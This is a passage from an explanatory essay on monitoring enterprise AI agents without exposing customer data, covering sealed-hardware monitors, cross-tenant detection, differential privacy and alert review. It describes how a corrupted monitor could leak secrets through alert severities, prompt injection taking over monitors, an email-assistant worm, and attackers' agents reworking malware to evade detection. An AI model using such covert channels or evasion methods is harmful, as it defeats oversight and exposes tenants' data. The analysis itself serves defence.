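where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This limit holds even if someone has rewritten the detector to steal data, which makes it more useful than a promise about the detector's intentions.

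An honest detector reveals much less than this on average, because most traces raise no alert. If 1% of traces raise one, and the 64 alert values are equally likely, the average is about 0.14 bits per trace: 0.08 for whether there was an alert and 0.06 for which one it was.

The limit rises quickly when the operator attaches anything else:

| What leaves the vault | Most it can carry | Where the extra bits come from |
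|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | 6 bits | |
| The same, sent at any minute within an hour | 11.9 bits | 60 possible minutes |
| The same, with one transcript number out of 1,000 | 16 bits | 1,000 possible numbers |
| The same, with any five of 1,000 transcript numbers | 48.9 bits | About 8.25 trillion possible sets |
| The same, with a 128-bit alert number that the monitor chooses | 134 bits | A number that looks random but need not be |
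| The same, with 1,000 characters of free text | 6,006 bits | 64 possible symbols per character |

(Each row after the first adds one thing to the category and severity.)

Suppose Ms Harlow would settle for an amount below £1 million. To the nearest thousand pounds, that is one of 1,000 values, or about 10 bits, so a corrupted detector could leak it in two bare alerts. A random 12-character password holds about 79 bits and would take 14 alerts. If alerts could include free text, a single one could carry both the amount and the password, along with a plausible explanation.

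The alert number is the least obvious of these channels, but at 128 bits it is long enough to hold a common type of encryption key. Having the tenant's software assign the numbers prevents this. The service can also send alerts at fixed times, so that their timing carries no information, and cap the number sent each day. It can send explanations and transcript numbers only to the tenant, which already has the records.

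The number of bits released does not show how sensitive the information is, since a single bit can reveal whether a company is about to be sold. If the operator can also change the question each day, ten yes-or-no answers will find Ms Harlow's figure by halving the range each time. The limit on each alert therefore protects tenants only if someone also controls changes to the detector.

Narrow alerts also make safety worse. If OpenAI's staff see only "cyber, severity 3", they can't tell an attack from a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share the content. The customers most willing to share will be those whose content was innocent, so OpenAI's estimate of its error rate could be badly skewed.

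### Checking what the detector looks for

Attestation can establish that today's monitor is the same program as yesterday's, but somebody has to read the detection rules to confirm that the program looks for cyberattacks and ignores merger talks.

Operators have a good reason to keep those rules secret. Some tenants may be attackers, or may have had their credentials stolen by one, and anyone who knows exactly what triggers an alert can word requests to avoid it. The likely compromise is to give tenants a fingerprint of the rules without letting them read the rules.

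The fingerprint also has to cover the whole detector. The hardware measures the software at the start, but much of a language-model monitor's behaviour depends on its instructions. If the program fetches these from the operator's server after starting, an employee could add "also flag anything about an unannounced merger" without changing the measurement. The measured program must contain the instructions and the model's weights, or refuse to run if it doesn't recognise their hashes.

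The tenant can do some checking without seeing the rules if it receives a readable copy of every message that leaves the vault and compares the alerts with its own logs. If a detector had been changed to look for mergers, it would flag harmless work by the merger team, and the firm would probably notice. The firm could miss a subtler change. For example, a corrupted detector could raise alerts only for real problems but use the severity of each alert, 2 or 3, to encode one bit of Ms Harlow's settlement figure. Ten alerts would reveal the figure, even though each would look reasonable.

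An independent assessor could check more by reading the rules under a confidentiality agreement and building the program itself. It would then sign the program's hash, and the tenant's key service would release keys only to programs with that signature. The operator could no longer change the detector without the assessor's approval. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors may give them access to its monitoring systems. That would be a start, but OpenAI has not announced any role for them in approving each version.

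An assessor with full access to a detector could still miss a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that no practical amount of testing will find. For some kinds of model, even reading all the weights doesn't reveal it. There is no evidence that any safety monitor has such a backdoor, but an assessor that wants real assurance should examine how the operator trained the detector as well as the finished model.

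Updates are a further difficulty, because attack methods change quickly and each new rule produces a new hash. If tenants insist on an assessor's approval every time, they may go a week without protection against a new attack. If they accept every update automatically, the operator can again install whatever it likes. A reasonable compromise would be to accept urgent updates immediately but record each one in a public log that the operator can't edit, so that an assessor can examine it afterwards. The operator could still install a malicious update, but the log would contain evidence of it.

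### Attacks on the hardware

Sealed hardware has a poor security record. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX, an earlier type of sealed hardware. The attack needed only software running on the same machine, and it extracted the key that the hardware used to sign attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer produce a report that passes the tenant's signature check. The tenant then sends its encryption key to a machine that the attacker can read. Intel issued fixes, but other attacks followed.

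A more recent attack, TEE.fail, came in October 2025 from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. The same data written to the same place in memory always has the same encrypted form, so the researchers recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD hardware by watching for repeats. These included the keys for signing attestation reports, which let them forge the reports. They also used forged reports to get around the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips, which do most of the computation in running a language model.

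Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. This is fair, but a sealed monitor is supposed to keep out the machine's owner, who has that access. This is a reason for caution about claims such as those of 0G (2026), which sells model access on machines run by many separate operators. 0G says that its use of Intel and Nvidia hardware makes unauthorised access "physically impossible", but TEE.fail had defeated Intel and Nvidia hardware of this kind five months earlier.

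The attack is more worrying in 0G's case than in OpenAI's. An unknown operator can take as long as it needs to attach a device to a machine on its own premises. In a large data centre, an attacker would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues, and then find the machine handling the right tenant's records. Apple makes finding the right machine harder by sending requests through an outside relay, so that nobody can easily steer one person's data to a machine they have tampered with. For the law firm, a sealed monitor in a well-run data centre would still be much better than a promise that staff won't read its records. A defence ministry might reasonably want the monitor to run in a building it owns.

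Information can leak without an attack on the hardware. The machine's owner can usually see the size of each encrypted record and how long the monitor took to process it, and a trace that takes ten times as long as usual probably contained something interesting. The monitoring program can also have ordinary faults. It reads text written by strangers, and sealed hardware does nothing to stop an instruction planted in that text from taking over the monitor. This is another reason to restrict the monitor's output to a few fixed values.

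### Computing on encrypted data instead

Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first made possible in 2009, offers a way to analyse records without trusting a chip. It lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. The operator would run its detector on the encrypted trace, and only the tenant could decrypt the result. The operator's servers would hold no readable trace for an attacker to steal. The operator could also keep its rules secret, because they would never leave its servers.

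The difficulty is that this method is very slow. DARPA, the US military's research agency, said in 2021 that a calculation taking a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks with this method on a conventional server. Special chips and better algorithms have since reduced the gap, but it remains very large for anything the size of a language model.

A related method, secure multiparty computation, divides the data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. It protects the data only if the servers do not collude. *PUMA* (2023) reported using it to run LLaMA-7B, a small language model, at about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token explanation of one alert would take nearly 17 hours. Later systems are faster, but sealed hardware avoids most of this delay because the model inside it works on ordinary decrypted text.

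Encrypted computation is more practical for small jobs, such as checking whether a password in a trace appears on a list of stolen ones. A service could use it for a few such checks on the most sensitive records and use sealed hardware to read full traces. But the operator would learn the results only if the tenant chose to decrypt and share them. A firm would gladly share results showing that its agents had been the victims of a thief, but it could discard results showing that it was misusing the model itself.

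## Finding patterns that span several organisations

Sealed hardware and encrypted computation protect a tenant's records while a monitor reads them. But some harm is visible only when the operator compares records from several tenants, and the comparison could reveal information about each of them.

The clearest case is an attacker who works through several tenants at once. Suppose the thief who copied the law firm's access key also has keys from nine other companies, and sends 200 requests through the ten keys in rotation. Each company's records contain 20 requests that look like ordinary IT work. Only someone who combines the ten companies' records can tell that the requests are steps in a break-in.

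A model that fails in the same way everywhere is easier to miss, because there is no attacker. Suppose the model behind the law firm's agent sends a file to the wrong person once in 10,000 tasks, and 500 firms each give it 2,000 tasks a month. Each firm can expect one such accident every five months. If an update doubles the rate, a firm will have one about every two and a half months and will probably blame bad luck. An operator counting across all 500 firms would see the total rise from about 100 a month to about 200, when chance alone usually moves it by about 10. Models do repeat the same failure this way. In the hotel tests by Baig and colleagues, two models obeyed a fake system directive in all their trials.

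Agents of different firms can also act on each other. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote emails with text that made an AI email assistant copy it into its own messages, which then infected other assistants. If such text spread from a supplier's agent to a manufacturer's agent and then to the agent of the manufacturer's bank, the manufacturer would see only one strange message arrive and another leave. An operator with all three companies as tenants could trace the chain back to the supplier.

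### The operation against 50 organisations

When Anthropic opened the beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it cited an operation against about 50 organisations to show why the system was needed, Abdullahi reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the operation to a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. The group's agents worked on separate parts of the attack in parallel. The group saved stolen credentials, target lists and standing instructions so that each new session could resume mid-campaign. Another 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military contract postings.

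The targets included hospitals, energy companies and government agencies. The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and copied citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

However, the 50 organisations were the group's targets, and Anthropic doesn't say that any of them was its customer. The accounts it banned belonged to the attackers, so it could understand the operation by linking those accounts and their sessions, without comparing the records of innocent customers. The case is therefore good evidence for monitoring across sessions and accounts, but weak evidence for monitoring across tenants.

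Two other cases in the report are more relevant. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed access keys, then rotated requests among the working ones so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. No single owner would have had all of the hacktivist's traffic. In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, which then released the vendor's keys to several AI providers. A follow-on campaign used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in about four days. If the attacker spaced the attempts evenly, a warning at the end of the first day would have reached about 22 of the companies before they were targeted.

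Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Apart from one case of distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), none involved the Mythos-class models that its 30-day rule covers. The rule may still be necessary, since the same attacker could do more damage with a more capable model, but the evidence for it comes from other models.

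### Pooling traces or sharing indicators

Putting every tenant's traces in one store and letting the monitor search all of them would reveal the most about such patterns. Anthropic's 30-day rule makes this technically possible for customers who connect directly and leave their records on its servers. With pooled traces, the operator doesn't have to know in advance what it is looking for. An investigator who finds a strange instruction in one trace can search for it in all the others. But this requires a login that covers every tenant, so a planted instruction could get the investigating agent to look for Ms Harlow's file. Pooling only flagged traces would expose less, but it would miss tenants where nothing looked wrong.

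Security teams have long shared indicators instead. These are short technical facts, such as an internet address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file. In the invoice case, the operator could send every tenant the address of the page with the white text and a hash of the hidden instruction. Each tenant would then search its own records, and nobody would have to hand over a trace.

An indicator can still identify the victim. Attackers often imitate their target's website, so a warning about a fake login page for one law firm reveals the target to its rivals. Hashing doesn't always hide an indicator. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match.

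Indicators also go out of date. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco argued with his "pyramid of pain" that attackers can change a file's hash with almost no effort but find it hard to change how they work. AI has made the easy changes even easier. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it.

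### Detectors trained on many organisations' data

A detector that has learned how attackers behave should stay useful longer than a list of their addresses. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. It summarised each account's activity and used the findings to update its classifiers and activation probes. It concluded that the most dangerous actors now stand out by how they orchestrate their work, which a list of addresses can't capture, rather than by technical skill. Customers can benefit from what Anthropic learned without receiving any of the accounts' text.

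A trained model can reveal something about its training data, though. Classifiers tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this to work out whether a record had been in the training set. The attack's typical accuracy was 94% on models they had trained on shopping records with Google's service and 74% on those trained with Amazon's, against 50% for guessing. A rival with a copy of a phishing email could use the same method to test whether Ms Harlow's firm had received it, if that firm was the only likely source of the email in the training data.

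Models that write text can reveal more. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce passages of its training data, including a person's contact details. An operator can lower these risks by training mainly on attackers' accounts and by giving tenants only a category, without a confidence score or a written explanation.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic avoids the problem by not using customers' content to train models or classifiers, according to Help Net Security. These customers therefore benefit from detectors that Anthropic built from other people's traffic, without contributing their own. This arrangement is fair for any one bank, but if most banks choose it, the detectors may learn little about normal work at a bank and could raise more false alarms there.

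### Summaries of groups

In 2024 Anthropic built Clio, a system that finds patterns in conversations without people having to read them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). The software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

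Clio has caught at least one pattern across accounts, in which a network of automated accounts used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the network as a whole did, and Anthropic removed it. Anthropic also ran Clio on some of its API traffic for safety investigations, but excluded certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so the results did not cover the companies with the strictest privacy terms.

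A shared monitor that used this method should set its minimum group size in tenants, because one large tenant's agents could fill a group alone. But a minimum of, say, 20 tenants would hide a campaign against five. A minimum also doesn't stop someone from padding a group with false records. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) inserted invented chats designed to end up in the same group as a target's medical chat. Knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The targets were also invented, but a tenant could try the same attack on a rival.

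Researchers at Google, inspired by Clio, designed an alternative with stronger privacy protection. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups conversations and extracts keywords with methods that limit how much any one conversation can affect the result. A model then writes the descriptions from the keywords alone. This loses some detail, but the protection no longer depends on a model identifying what is private.

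### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

An operator exposes the least data if it asks each tenant for a single number, such as how many times its agents opened a page with hidden instructions. Secure aggregation lets the operator learn the total without learning any tenant's number. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which each pair of participants agrees on a random number, then one adds it to its count and the other subtracts it.

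Here is a small example in which everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result, so that −18 becomes 82:

| Tenant | True count | Random numbers | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Harlow's firm | 3 | +58, +21 | 82 |
| The other side's firm | 0 | −58, +40 | 82 |
| A bank | 1 | −21, −40 | 40 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 204, which becomes 04 |

Both law firms send 82, although one has three signals and the other has none. Real systems use much larger numbers and can keep working when participants drop out halfway. A dishonest tenant could still send a huge false count to set off an alarm. *Prio* (2017), by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, describes how servers can check that a hidden number is within an allowed range without learning the number.

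The total can still give away one tenant's number, as a dashboard average can when a new firm joins. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let M be a procedure that turns tenants' data into a published result, with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one tenant's data, and for any set S of possible results,

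Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0, every result is equally likely with or without the tenant. This is noninterference for a system that uses randomness, but it also means the result can't reveal a campaign. At ε = 1, including the tenant can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. A rival who thought it 50% likely that Ms Harlow's firm had reported an incident could become at most 73% sure after reading the total, provided the other tenants' counts were independent of her firm's.

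### A campaign in a noisy count

Suppose 1,000 tenants together produce about 100 background signals in a day, mostly false alarms. A campaign then adds three signals at each of 50 tenants. (The numbers are invented.)

The service caps each tenant's count at 3, so adding or removing one tenant changes the total by at most 3. It then adds to the total a random number from a Laplace distribution of scale 3, whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every 3 units away from zero. One tenant can therefore change the probability of any published total by at most a factor of e, so ε = 3/3 = 1.

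If background signals arise independently, their total has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of √100 = 10. The Laplace noise has a spread of √2 × 3, or about 4.2. Together they give

√(10² + 4.2²) ≈ 11

The campaign's 150 extra signals are nearly 14 times this spread, far too many to be explained by chance. The cap removes about five background signals at the affected tenants, which makes little difference. A campaign against five tenants adds only 15 signals, about 1.4 times the spread, and chance alone would produce an excess that large roughly one day in 12.

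It would be easy to blame privacy for missing the small campaign, but the noise is not the main cause. The table compares the two campaigns under different conditions:

| What the service publishes | Total spread | 50 tenants (150 signals) | 5 tenants (15 signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact count | 10 | 15 times the spread | 1.5 times |
| One count with noise, ε = 1 | 10.9 | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
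| The same, for a signal with no background | 4.2 | 35 times | 3.5 times |
| A count every day for 30 days, ε = 1 in total | 128 | 1.2 times | 0.1 times |

Even an exact count would miss the small campaign, because the background hides it. A more specific signal helps much more than removing the noise. If the service counts visits to one malicious web address that no honest agent would open, it can detect even the campaign against five tenants. But somebody has to know the address first, and a service that watches 10,000 addresses will get some false alarms from the noise alone.

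The last row shows the main drawback of protecting privacy this way. Each published count reveals a little more about every tenant, and by the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. Thirty daily counts at ε = 1 give a total of 30, and e^30 is about ten trillion, which is too loose a bound to give useful protection. Keeping the total at 1 requires 30 times as much noise each day, which hides even the large campaign. More careful accounting reduces the noise needed but doesn't remove the trade-off. An operator could instead publish nothing on ordinary days and release only a noisy yes or no when the count passes a threshold, which uses up the privacy allowance much more slowly.

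The total also doesn't, and shouldn't, show which tenants the campaign hit. The operator can respond by sending a new detection rule to all 1,000 tenants. Each then searches its own records, so the affected ones find out privately.

### What the 2026 products compare

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly states whether its new system compares one customer's records with another's. In September Anthropic wrote that data has to be "correlated across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one customer. OpenAI says its system looks for patterns in "related interactions" but doesn't define "related".

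Enterprise Frontier Safeguards appears from its design to compare content only within one customer's records. Each customer's records are kept in that customer's own storage under its own key, and Exame reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, the system covers an environment the customer has configured for it. On Bedrock the data never leaves Amazon's environment, so Anthropic can't compare it with the records of customers who connect directly. Software with permission to use many customers' keys could still carry a finding from one scan to the next, but Anthropic hasn't described doing this.

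The companies can compare alerts, however, since both receive them without the underlying records. If 12 customers had alerts about stolen credentials on the same day, Anthropic could notice, but it couldn't tell from the alerts alone whether one thief or several were responsible.

They may also be able to compare how customers connect. OpenAI's data guide distinguishes customer content from "system data", such as metadata and usage data, which OpenAI collects to run its services. If system data includes network addresses, software could detect one address using the keys of ten unrelated companies without reading any prompts. This is probably the easiest way to detect the hacktivist's method, although an attacker can avoid it by using a different connection for each key.

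A customer should ask whether the monitoring software ever analyses two customers' records together, or keeps anything from one to use on another. OpenAI's guide refers to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, which may contain the company's answer. If both companies answer no, the customer's data is better isolated, but an attacker who rotates keys can still hide from the scans.

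### How other industries share

Banks have pooled warnings about attacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members can report an attack without revealing their identity to other members. The colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol show how widely recipients may share a report, from red (only the people in the exchange) to clear (anyone). This is close to sharing indicators, and it depends on someone at the bank noticing the attack and deciding to report it.

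US airlines share much more. Since 2007 they have contributed flight data to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs with the Federal Aviation Administration. MITRE combines the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare itself with the industry but not with a named competitor, and the programme's rules allow the data to be used only for safety. Combining the data can reveal that a warning that is rare at each airline is common on one approach to one airport. This makes the programme a good example to follow for finding faults that one AI model repeats in many fleets of agents. AI developers would be less well placed than MITRE to run such a programme, because they would be collecting evidence about faults in a product they sell.

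Sharing can also decline over time. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme distributes indicators between companies and agencies. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A shared monitor is less exposed to such a decline because it collects signals automatically, as long as tenants don't switch collection off.

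AI companies will also need to share information with each other, since an attacker with keys from several providers can divide the work among them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic says it also shared intelligence from its September cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

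### The objection from rivals

The tenants of a shared monitor may be competitors, and even a count of alerts can reveal what a competitor is doing. Suppose only three investment banks in a city use the service, and alerts about confidential documents double in a week. No document has leaked, but a trader might reasonably guess that a large deal is under way. A bank could decide that an occasional early warning isn't worth this risk, especially if it already has a good security team.

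Caps and noise partly answer the objection by limiting what anyone can learn about a single bank, even if only three take part, though with so few banks the noise would also hide most campaigns. They don't hide what is true of the whole group. If the agents of 400 manufacturers all become busier, a noisy count will show it quite accurately, and some people would pay for that information before the official figures came out. Differential privacy can't prevent this, because it is designed to allow facts about groups to be revealed.

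The better reply is to restrict what the service counts and who sees the result. The service should collect data on visits to known malicious pages, which reveal little about a bank's business, and leave document alerts, which reveal a lot, with each tenant. The operator can also keep the total to itself and send tenants only the new detection rule. Tenants then have to trust the operator with the total, which may be too much to ask if the operator sells other products to the same industry.

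Rivals also have a strong reason to take part, since an attacker who succeeds against one of them will often try the next. According to Help Net Security, the bank security chiefs who advised Anthropic include those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi. These banks compete for the same clients but already cooperate on security. They would probably accept a shared list of malicious addresses readily, but would be much less willing to share a daily count of their agents' document alerts.

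## Who receives an alert, who may look and who may act

The monitor raises an alert when it finds a pattern in one tenant's records or across many tenants' records, and someone must then check whether the alert is correct. In the 2026 products, that person usually works for the tenant. The developer can read much less than the tenant's staff can, but can still cut off the tenant's access.

### From alert to closed case

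Suppose the law firm uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards when the thief with its access key sends his three requests.

1. **Creation.** A scan links the requests and creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi lists a harm category, a case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts among its contents. It contains no prompts or responses.
2. **Delivery.** The case reaches the firm through its cloud storage or an API. The firm can feed it into the software where its security team collects alerts from other tools. Anthropic gets an alert too, Metz reports.
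3. **Investigation.** A reviewer at the firm looks up the three transcripts and asks the IT department whether anyone there wrote the requests. Nobody did.
4. **Action.** The firm cancels the key and checks what else the thief reached.
5. **Report.** The firm tells Anthropic what it found. Abdullahi gives the time for a reply as seven calendar days.

The third step depends on the firm having its own readable log. Its team can't directly read the archived copies, so without such a log it might have three identifiers but no records to look them up in.

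Seven days is a reasonable time for writing a report, but far too long for stopping a thief. A case file can also sit in a storage folder for a week if nobody has arranged for it to reach a person, so the firm should send new cases to a queue that someone watches at weekends. Anthropic's September announcement gives no penalty for a late reply, and the company does not seem to have said what happens if it disbelieves one. (Some tenants will get no cases at all for part of their work. Workspaces in HIPAA mode, a setting for US health data, are outside the system.)

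OpenAI's Private Safety Processing divides the information in much the same way, though OpenAI has published less about the steps:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | Harm category, case status, identifiers of flagged transcripts | The "full" alert; OpenAI doesn't list its fields |
| Developer receives | An alert and monitoring metadata | Category and severity |
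| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, from its own systems |
| What the customer sends back | Its findings, within seven days | Nothing required in the preview; content if it chooses |
| What the developer may do | Enforce its usage policy | Use the signal to decide on enforcement |

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI still looked far apart. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since largely moved to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Gogia also warned that zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work rather than removing it, and that OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record for the customer.

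### Why somebody has to look

The size of that burden depends mainly on how rare real harm is. Suppose a service monitors a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are truly harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, and better than many real detectors manage.)

The monitor raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts a day on average, and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are right is

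9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

So fewer than one alert in 100 is right, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of sessions. Catching more of the harm barely helps:

| Change to the monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every harmful session | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
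| A second check removes 95% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

The last row shows why OpenAI and others run layered monitors. But with the second check, the service misses about 1.5 harmful sessions a day instead of 0.5. The check also works this well only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If a phrase such as "extract the password table" makes both models flag a session, the second will repeat the first one's errors.

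Without the second check, the service needs about 250 hours of human review a day if each alert takes 15 minutes, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, reviewers at Anthropic or Amazon would do any human review. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers must now staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security. For many customers, the reviewers' time will probably be the largest cost of the system.

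The alert workload varies by customer. If 500 tenants share the million sessions equally, each gets about two alerts a day, or half an hour's work. A bank that runs 100,000 sessions a day gets about 101, which would keep three people busy.

The small tenant will see a true alert about once every 53 days, after more than 100 false ones. By then a reviewer is likely to be closing cases without investigating them. An operator could keep reviewers attentive by having the tenant's own audit team occasionally stage a harmful session, much as airports test staff by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The tenant could also use the staged sessions to measure how many real cases reviewers miss, which it could not learn from ordinary work.

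### What the developer can do without reading anything

Automated safeguards still act on each request, whatever arrangement a customer has for its records. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes response steering: if a classifier flags a request as a likely attempt to get spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the model's system prompt to change the answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the model from answering. Neither measure requires an employee to read the request.

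Anthropic can also warn a customer, or suspend or end its access. These steps are harder to take fairly based on an alert alone. If Anthropic or OpenAI learns only that the law firm has a serious cyber alert, it can't tell whether the firm is attacking someone or a thief is using the firm's key. Suspending the whole account would stop the thief but also lock out every uninvolved lawyer. Cancelling the one key would do less damage, but this is possible only if the developer's metadata shows which key the requests came from.

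Suspending users based on their number of alerts would penalise organisations that run many sessions. The bank with 100,000 sessions a day gets about 100 false alerts. An attacker with his own account might run 20 harmful sessions and set off 19 alerts. A rule that suspends anyone with more than 50 alerts would suspend the bank but not the attacker. Dividing alerts by sessions fixes this, since the bank's rate is 0.1% and the attacker's is 95%.

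If the attacker has stolen the bank's key, his 19 alerts are mixed in with the bank's 100 false ones. The bank's daily total varies by about 10 by chance, so a total of 119 would be unusual but wouldn't prove an attack. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell the attacker's sessions from the bank's, and only the bank can do that. This is a good reason for the developer to ask the bank before suspending access, unless the possible harm is so severe that waiting a day for an answer would be reckless.

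A request for information only works if it reaches someone. AWS sends these requests to the email address on a Bedrock customer's account and may suspend customers that don't reply. In many companies, that address belongs to whoever opened the account years ago. A firm could lose access to the agents that pay its suppliers because an email went to a former employee. Checking the address takes a minute.

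### Appeals

Appeals over consumer or ordinary business accounts go to the developer's own staff. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and the safeguards team can then investigate.

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to one firm, which complained publicly that it had been given no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic restored the accounts, and that the only apparent justification for the suspension was a false positive, probably from an automated system. The article suggests that the bad publicity may have helped, in which case a firm with fewer followers might have waited longer.

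Anthropic reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them, but the totals don't show which. They also don't give an error rate, since many people with a good case never appeal and some with a bad one do. Nor do they separate companies from private users, who probably make up most of the total.

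Under Private Safety Processing, an appeal depends on evidence that OpenAI doesn't have. Customers can investigate using their own systems, and OpenAI writes that they "can choose to share relevant information" if they want to contest a decision. A software company loses little by sharing a transcript. The law firm would have to show OpenAI part of Ms Harlow's file to prove that its agent had done nothing wrong, and she may refuse. The customers with the most sensitive data, for whom the system was designed, could therefore find it hardest to appeal.

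The firm could edit a transcript before sending it to OpenAI. To make such edits detectable, OpenAI's software could sign each record as it writes it, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. The transcript identifiers in the alert would also stop the firm from sending three innocent conversations in place of the flagged ones. For privileged material, an outside lawyer whom both sides accept could read the transcripts and report only whether they support the alert. OpenAI's preview mentions none of these measures.

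### When the operator's staff may look

Some tenants still let the operator's staff review flagged records because they either don't qualify for the new systems or haven't turned on fully automated review. The controls on staff matter a good deal for these tenants.

Anthropic's 30-day rule includes several of the usual access controls. Only a small set of approved reviewers may open a conversation, through what Anthropic calls a controlled access path, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic gives a flag from its automated systems as one example of a reason to open that path, so a customer might ask what the other reasons are. Eligible organisations can also have access transparency logs. The published rule includes no step for the customer to approve a review, and it sets no limit on how long a reviewer may keep a conversation open.

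Cloud companies have for years let customers decide whether support engineers may see their data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs a customer's data to fix a fault has to request access. Once Microsoft approves the request, it goes to someone the customer has chosen, and it lapses if that person doesn't answer within four days. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time. Google Cloud has a similar product called Access Approval, and also gives customers logs showing the reason for each access. Both companies make exceptions, including for legal demands.

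These tools suit a support engineer better than a misuse reviewer. A customer with a broken database wants the engineer to look, but asking for approval from a customer that is using its agents to build malware would warn it and let it refuse. Approval works well when a customer appeals, or when everyone suspects an outside thief. For other cases, a tenant and an operator could agree in advance on a different approver, such as the tenant's audit committee, so that the people under suspicion don't decide.

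A useful entry in the access log would give the reviewer's name, the record opened, the alert that justified opening it, and the times at which access began and ended. The log deters a curious reviewer only if somebody checks it, which the tenant could do automatically by looking for any access without a matching alert. A common way to make a log resistant to tampering is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, but the tenant could detect this if it received a copy of the latest hash every hour.

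AWS goes further for most of Bedrock with what it calls zero operator access, a design meant to prevent its staff from gaining access. But according to its page, this policy is subject to AWS's abuse checks, such as possible staff review of flagged Fable traffic. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content of deployments under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

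### Letting the customer review itself

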